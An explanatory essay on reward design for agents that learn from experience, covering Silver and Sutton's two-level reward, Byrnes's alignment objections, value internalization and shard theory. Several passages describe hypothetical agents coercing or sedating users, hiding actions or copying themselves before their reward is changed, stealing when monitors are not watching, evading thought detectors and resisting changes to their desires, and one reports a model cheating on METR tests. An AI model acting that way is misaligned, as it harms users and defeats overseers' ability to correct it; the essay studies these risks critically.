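Developers often train language models on people's opinions of an answer, usually formed before the answer has had any effect. An expert may approve a health assistant's advice without finding out whether it made anyone healthier. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that such rewards confine an agent to strategies its raters already appreciate. They prefer *grounded* rewards, which measure what happened after the agent acted, such as a user's heart rate or exam results. A person's report can be grounded too. Someone who has eaten a cake can say whether it was tasty, which is better evidence than an expert's opinion of the recipe.

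No single measurement would work as the reward for a general-purpose assistant. Silver and Sutton therefore suggest that the reward function could be a neural network that takes in the agent's whole interaction with the user and the environment and outputs one number. The network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken for a user who wants to get fitter, or use exam results for one who wants to learn Spanish. Users would also report how satisfied they are, and these reports would adjust the network.

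Silver and Sutton call this a two-level optimisation. They give no formula, but their description amounts to something like this:

lower level: π_η = the policy that maximises the expected sum of r_η

upper level: η\* = the parameters whose policy π_η satisfies the user most

Here r_η is the reward network, with parameters η. The lower level runs all the time without help, while the upper level uses occasional reports from the user.

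Suppose a fitness assistant computes its reward from wristband data, starting with one point for every thousand steps the user takes and one for every hour of sleep. An evening run adds 4,000 steps but shortens sleep by an hour, for a net gain of 3 points, so the assistant learns to recommend it. After a week the user reports being exhausted, and in response to this single report the upper level raises the weight on sleep to 5. The run now earns 4 − 5 = −1, so the assistant learns from the wristband data to stop recommending it.

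This proposal is close to the optimal reward framework of Singh and colleagues, with the user's satisfaction in place of fitness. Silver and Sutton point out a similar connection in a footnote. But Singh's search tested bad reward functions on simulated agents and discarded them. Here the agent has only one lifetime, and a real user has to put up with each bad reward function until the network improves.

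### What each level can correct

Silver and Sutton present this flexibility as a safety advantage. A fixed system may no longer suit the world after a pandemic or a hardware fault, whereas an agent that learns from experience can adjust. If the user's gym closes, for example, recommendations to go there stop producing steps, and the lower level corrects the assistant's outdated values. If the user injures a knee, steps become a bad measure of what the user wants. The wristband can't detect that, so the upper level has to correct the reward using the user's complaints.

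Their example is the thought experiment of an AI that maximises paperclips. They argue that signs of human concern would change its reward before it used up the Earth's resources, much as people set goals for one another and revise them when somebody exploits them. They concede that this approach guarantees nothing, and that agents which act on their own for long periods give people fewer opportunities to intervene.

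Relying on so little human feedback also has drawbacks. If the assistant makes 20 recommendations a day and the user rates it once a week, it makes 140 recommendations before anyone can object to the current reward. By then, the assistant has also had a week to influence what the user thinks. Carroll and colleagues found the same problem with judging Bob's recommendations by his final preferences.

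*Experience Is More Than Reward* (2026), an essay on a personal blog, objects that Silver and Sutton never explain how the process would work. For example, they don't specify which signal should take priority when two conflict, or how context should change a signal's meaning. Ten hours of sleep might mean that the user has recovered from a hard week or is ill.

### Byrnes's objections

Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees that powerful AI will probably come from agents of this kind, but he thinks the plan for steering them would fail. He interprets the upper level as a small learning system inside the reward function. The user presses a "good" or "bad" button, and the system picks weights for perhaps 100 measurements, from body mass index to company profits. His main objection is that any choice of weights would make a sufficiently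 powerful agent dangerous, so a better method of choosing them wouldn't help.

For example, if the fitness assistant's reward gives any positive weight to steps, an agent with enough power over the user could earn more by forcing the user to exercise all day. Shifting the weight to sleep would give the agent a reason to sedate the user. If the reward includes the user's reported satisfaction, the agent can get good reports by threatening the user.

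Developers already handle milder versions of this problem by running an agent, watching what it does, adjusting the reward and running it again. Byrnes expects this to keep working for quite a while, then fail abruptly once agents can plan well enough to anticipate the developer's changes and work around them. An agent that expects people to change its reward might hide what it's doing, or copy itself to another computer, before anyone presses "bad". Rewarding only short-term results, such as the user's fitness over the next hour, would give the agent less reason to scheme, but Byrnes points out that it would also give up the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton hope to gain.

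His version with 100 weights is narrower than their proposal, as he partly admits by calling his interpretation a big "if". Their reward network takes in conversations as well as measurements, so it could in principle give a low reward for steps that the user took under threat. A wider range of reward functions probably does include better ones, but the system would still have to identify them from the user's reports, and a user can only report coercion while free to do so.

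Byrnes also reads Silver and Sutton as claiming that they already know how to solve the problem, at least in broad outline. This seems a little unfair, since they describe their idea as a sketch of one approach and say that more research is needed. Sutton replied on X, and Byrnes answered him there. They mainly disagree about whether an agent capable enough to be worth building would tamper with its user's feedback, and neither side has an experiment that could settle it.

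In the discussion below his post, Byrnes made a smaller prediction: AI companies would correct the dishonesty of models such as o3 very soon and without any new ideas, though he asked whether he was missing something. More than a year later, GPT-5.6 Sol was still cheating in METR's tests. The usual process of finding and fixing problems may therefore already be harder than he assumed.

His argument is about agents that get nearly all their behaviour from reinforcement learning. Chatbots get most of theirs by imitating human text, he says, so when one acts kindly, that is some evidence that it isn't secretly indifferent to people. If an agent without this background saw a man join a queue and come away with ice cream, it would learn how to get ice cream, but only its reward function could give it a reason to think that pushing in was wrong.

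### Rewards that depend on thoughts

Byrnes complains that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning will probably spend a few paragraphs on what the reward function should be and the rest on how to maximise it. He says neuroscientists interested in AI likewise study how rewards train the brain but mostly ignore the innate circuits that produce those rewards. He wants a research field that works on reward functions.

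He calls a reward function *behaviourist* if it depends only on what the agent visibly does and on the state of the outside world. Rewards for grams in a bin, coins or passed tests are behaviourist. A *non-behaviourist* reward also depends on what the agent is thinking. A curiosity bonus, for example, depends on what the agent expected to see.

In his view, the trouble with behaviourist rewards is that a penalty for stealing is really a penalty for getting caught. Suppose an agent gains 10 points from a theft, loses 50 if caught, and has a monitor that catches one theft in ten. Stealing then earns 10 − 5 = 5 points on average. The designer can raise the penalty to 200, which lowers the average to −10. But an agent that can tell when the monitor isn't looking still gains 10 points from stealing then, so the harsher penalty mostly gives it a stronger reason to learn when it is safe to steal.

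*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (Byrnes, 2025) uses a thought experiment to show that people aren't always like this. An all-powerful being offers Byrnes a button that would get his spouse a small bubble tea but destroy a planet of billions of happy aliens, so far away that no signal from them could ever reach him. He wouldn't press it, even though nobody would ever find out. He says that thinking about the aliens' suffering is unpleasant in itself, as immediately as stubbing a toe, so his brain punishes him without any external consequence.

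It isn't obvious how inherited circuits could react to the thought of aliens that no human has ever met. Byrnes gives the simpler example of a large spider. Evolution can build a detector for a spider in plain view, but not for the knowledge that one is behind the sofa. If only the sight of the spider were unpleasant, closing your eyes would end the unpleasantness without removing the danger.

He suggests that the brain learns a predictor of its own innate reactions, and that this predictor can also trigger them. For social feelings, crude inherited detectors of faces, voices and touch would train the predictor whenever other people are present. When nobody is there, the predictor stops learning but keeps running, so it also responds to thoughts about people. This would explain why most people don't gradually learn to cheat their absent friends, although they could often get away with it.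 EvoHIL used a slightly similar safeguard, since its classifier learned to recognize success only from moments a human operator had confirmed.

Byrnes regards human social instincts as proof that some reward function can make an intelligent learner care about others, at least some of the time, but he doesn't claim to know what that function is. His account of the brain consists of hypotheses that still need experimental data. He also says that making a reward non-behaviourist is nowhere near enough, because curiosity is a non-behaviourist reward and would make a dangerous agent worse.

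A machine version would have to detect thoughts in a neural network's activity. Training against such a detector could backfire, as it can with the reasoning monitors that Rogero described. An agent that is penalised for thinking about theft might learn to plan thefts in terms the detector doesn't recognise. People seem to do something similar when they avoid thinking about where their meat comes from.

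### Why not infer what people want?

Alternatively, the agent could work out people's wishes from their behaviour, as Rob did with Alice's written reward. Byrnes suspects that such methods don't address the dangers he worries about most, though he isn't fully confident.

One of his reasons is that an agent that builds a model of the world from scratch has no variable labelled "human" or "what the human wants". Somebody would have to find those variables before the agent could learn about them. In most of the Lavaland experiments, the designers had supplied the terrain types, which made the inference much easier. A second worry is that an agent that defers to people because it is uncertain what they want loses that reason to defer once it believes it has learned all it can.

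Byrnes also guesses that the brain-like systems he expects wouldn't be compatible with these methods, or that compatible systems would be much less powerful. He isn't convinced that an agent that learns what one person wants now, and then wants the same thing, would do much to make superintelligence safe.

### When to stop updating an agent's desires

A designer also has to decide how closely the agent's desires should match the reward function. Byrnes distinguishes learning that changes beliefs, such as hearing that Kampala is the capital of Uganda, from learning that changes desires, such as trying a new activity and enjoying it. The longer an agent keeps updating its desires, the more closely they match the reward function, including its flaws. If the designer stops the updates early, the agent won't learn to exploit those flaws, but it will keep whatever desires it has at that point.

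Suppose the cleaning robot could make plans, and its owner froze its desires while everyone still ate in the kitchen. If the robot had come to want clean floors, it would do well even after the dirt moved to the bedroom. It would follow the dirt there, because it would still update its beliefs, and it would leave the potted plant alone. If it wanted more weight in its bin, it would dig up the plant as soon as it realised that soil has weight. If it wanted to be in the kitchen, it would keep going there after the dirt had moved. All three desires lead to much the same behaviour in the original flat, so the owner can't easily tell which one they are freezing.

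A designer also cannot count on an agent learning the right desire first. Byrnes expects an agent to learn "don't get caught misleading people" before "don't mislead people", because people get annoyed when they catch the agent misleading them. If so, stopping the learning early would preserve the wrong desire.

Byrnes also considers more selective approaches. A designer might find the concept of human flourishing inside the agent's network, make the agent strongly desire it and prevent that desire from fading. But the concept is a loose set of associations, which can conflict. Persuading an unhappy religious fundamentalist to give up their faith might count as flourishing by some associations and not by others. A person would think it over and consult their own reactions. Byrnes fears that an agent without human-like instincts would have no similar reactions to consult and might settle the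 question almost at random.

One commenter on Byrnes's post replied that models such as Claude already reason well about fairly unusual cases, using moral intuitions acquired in training. Byrnes had anticipated this and argued that even strange science-fiction cases aren't really new to such models, because the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it. He may be right, but this argument makes his claim difficult to test, since most cases anyone could think of probably resemble something in a model's training data.

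An agent might also protect its own desires. Byrnes has always avoided cigarettes because he doesn't want to become someone who craves them, and he calls this *deliberate incomplete exploration*. A machine could go further and edit its own learning algorithm, which is far easier than brain surgery. He expects agents with long-term aims to resist changes to their desires by default, much as a disarmament campaigner would refuse a drug that made him content with the world as it is. He doesn't think this is inevitable, because people are often glad that their desires changed as they got older. Such resistance helps the designer if the agent's desires are good, but an agent with bad desires will resist correction in the same way.

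Human brains face the same dilemma. A person who is afraid of spiders may meet thousands of harmless ones and stay afraid, because the brain predicts fear on seeing a spider and that prediction itself produces the fear. If the brain stops updating in the wrong place, it can preserve a phobia as well as a conscience. Byrnes describes the choice as one between two poisons and offers no solution.

### A caregiver who leaves

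Long after their parents have stopped watching, children still do many of the things their parents praised. An ordinary reinforcement learner would stop doing these things once the rewards stopped. In *Value Internalization*, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) propose that people learn a model of their caregiver's approval and later use it to reward themselves. They tested the idea on simulated agents.

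Each agent operated in a 5-by-5 grid with three obstacles and a green square. It could turn or move forward, it lost 0.045 points for each forward move, and an episode lasted 20 steps. A programmed caregiver gave the agent 0.4 points whenever it reached the green square, and a new grid then appeared. With the caregiver present, an agent that reached a green square five forward moves away gained a net 0.4 − 0.225 = 0.175 points, ignoring the discount. Without the caregiver, it lost 0.225 points by going there.

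The researchers removed the caregiver after 6,000 episodes, and the ordinary agents' performance quickly fell to zero. These agents were learning correctly, but the best policy under the remaining reward was never to move forward, so the reward no longer matched what the caregiver wanted.

Other agents had a second network, the *internal social reward* model, which learned to predict the caregiver's reward for each action in each state. Their total reward was

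U = Rₑ + P·Rₛ + (1 − P)·Rᵢ

Here Rₑ is the reward from the environment, Rₛ is the caregiver's reward and Rᵢ is the internal model's prediction. P is 1 while the caregiver is present and 0 after the caregiver leaves, so the prediction then replaces the caregiver's reward. These agents kept reaching the green square as often as agents whose caregiver had stayed.

The internal reward also helped in harder grids. Agents first trained with one obstacle spent another 6,000 episodes with five obstacles and no caregiver. They did significantly better than agents that stopped learning when the caregiver left, and did not differ significantly from agents that still received the real reward. With only ten runs of each kind, however, the experiment could have missed a modest difference. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner explain that the reward model only has to score one action at a time, whereas the policy has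 to find a whole route, so the reward may still be right when the old routes no longer work. Zheng's learned rewards also kept working after the agents' controls changed.

In a final task, the caregiver rewarded the agent when another player reached the green square. A boulder blocked that player's path, and only the agent could move it. Agents with an internal reward kept helping in new grids after the caregiver had left, while the others stopped. The researchers point out that a caregiver might more naturally have praised the agent for moving the boulder. An agent like theirs would then have learned that moving boulders was the goal, because it could not infer why the caregiver approved.

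### When the copy is poor, or out of date

The method failed when the researchers trained the internal model on a twelfth of the data. The agents earned increasing internal reward but reached the green square less often, and some learned to move in loops. Each doubling of the data had cut the model's prediction error by roughly a factor of ten. If that pattern held, using a twelfth of the data would make the error nearly 4,000 times as large. Further practice only helped the agents exploit a faulty reward, as it did for the Pong players that stopped receiving human comparisons too early.

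This raises the question of how long a childhood should last. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that an agent is ready for independence when

∂B/∂n < ∂C/∂n

where n is the amount of feedback it has received, B is the benefit of an accurate internal reward, and C is the cost of care. In other words, the caregiver should leave once the next piece of feedback would cost more than it was worth.

In a changing world, the benefit presumably also depends on how long the caregiver's values stay correct, which the experiments don't test. The grids became harder, but green squares were good throughout. If each green square instead took 0.1 points from the agent after the caregiver left, a square five moves away would still be worth 0.4 − 0.225 − 0.1 = 0.075 points to an agent with an internal reward. The agent would therefore keep going there. A more accurate copy of the caregiver's reward wouldn't help,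 because the caregiver's reward would be out of date.

### Values that form around reward

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's agents try to copy the caregiver's reward as exactly as they can. *Shard theory*, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out in 2022, gives a different account of where people's values come from. In this theory, reward strengthens whatever thoughts and actions led up to it. A child who drinks juice after reaching for a cup becomes more likely to reach for cups. Over the years, many such tendencies develop into *shards*, each of which influences decisions in certain situations, such as a liking for juice or a reluctance to lie to a friend. None of them has to aim at reward itself or match the rule that produced the reward.

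Byrnes accepts much of this. In the discussion below his first post, he describes an agent that receives a reward whenever someone presses a red button on the wall. The agent will probably come to want the button pressed, because the press has always come just before the reward. It may know that shorting a wire behind the wall would produce the same reward and still leave the wire alone, because shorting it would destroy what the agent values most. But if it ever tried the wire, its values would change and it would want to do so again, as with an addictive drug.

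Another participant in that discussion thought this arrangement was very delicate, because a stupid agent might be satisfied with videos of the button, while a slightly too clever one would start to care about the wire. Byrnes replied that no reward would follow the videos, so an agent that keeps learning would soon lose interest in them. His reply answers the concern about the videos better than the concern about the wire.

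CoinRun supports shard theory's claim that learned values need not copy the reward, since the agent ended up valuing the end of the level more than the coin. It also shows that values that differ from the reward may be no use to the designer. Turner has described how an AI that acquired good values early in training might protect them as it became more capable, and for such an agent an imperfect reward function would matter less. But the designer would have to make sure the agent acquired the right values early. Brown and Young's maze agents still favoured features of their first goal after retraining, which suggests that early mistakes could be hard to undo.

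### How much human upbringing proves

Physics World reports that Silver showed an audience a sped-up film of a baby crawling and playing with toys, and said that it gave "a different perspective of how a system might learn". The comparison is appealing because people adapt to new conditions throughout their lives, and most become adults others can live with.

Humans are good evidence that a mixture of innate drives and learned values can produce decent behaviour. Byrnes's existence proof requires only that some intelligent and ambitious people have good values. But a designer needs a method that works reliably, and humans have a much worse record of reliability. Byrnes mentions the Europeans who could have traded peacefully with Native Americans but often killed or enslaved them. He uses this as a warning about powerful AI that doesn't care about people. But those Europeans had ordinary human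 instincts and upbringings, so the example also counts against relying on human-like drives when one side is far more powerful than the other.

A commenter on Byrnes's later post pointed out that for most of history few people objected to slavery, even when they saw slaves suffer every day. He thinks much of today's morality came more from culture and argument than from instinct. If so, a machine with human social instincts would still lack much of what makes people behave well.

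The effect of upbringing also depends on the child's innate drives. Byrnes claims that attempts to teach callous people to care about others mostly teach them to fake it. If he is right, praise and blame work on most children because most children already want approval. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner built the same assumption into their agents, which counted the caregiver's reward as part of their own from the start. Byrnes believes that innate drives have fairly predictable effects on adult personality across ordinary childhoods, but he notes that extreme conditions, such as those of feral children, seem to matter. An AI's training would probably differ from an ordinary childhood even more than a feral child's upbringing does.

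Societies can also limit the damage when an upbringing goes wrong. Byrnes has suggested that people could trust AIs with human-like moral drives somewhat as they trust the next generation, without knowing what decisions it will make. A commenter replied that trusting each new generation has been tolerable only because later ones could repair its mistakes, and that advanced technology may soon allow mistakes nobody can repair.

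Byrnes replied that if human reasoning combined with human moral instincts can lead to good outcomes, it can do so in a machine too. He added that designers might have advantages over parents, such as being able to reduce an AI's desire for status. He admitted that one dominant AI would be an irreversible gamble, but defended his approach as perhaps the least bad option.

### Attempts to build such agents

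Silver now has the money to try his approach. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six 'cofounders'*, reports that Silver's London company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5 billion to pursue superintelligence through reinforcement learning. Junhyuk Oh, who will lead its reinforcement learning work, co-authored Zheng's study of rewards learned over many lifetimes. Sovereign AI (2026), a British government fund that has invested in the company, says Ineffable is building systems that learn continuously and go beyond human knowledge. Neither source describes what reward these systems will learn from, explains how users might correct it, or reports any results.

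Among systems with published results, EvoHIL may be the closest to Silver and Sutton's two levels. Its reward kept changing with an operator's feedback, though only on a few manipulation tasks. Byrnes says he has no good plan yet for a reward function that would make a powerful agent safe, and Rong and Kleiman-Weiner tested their agents only on small grids. None of these works reports a test of its proposal at scale.
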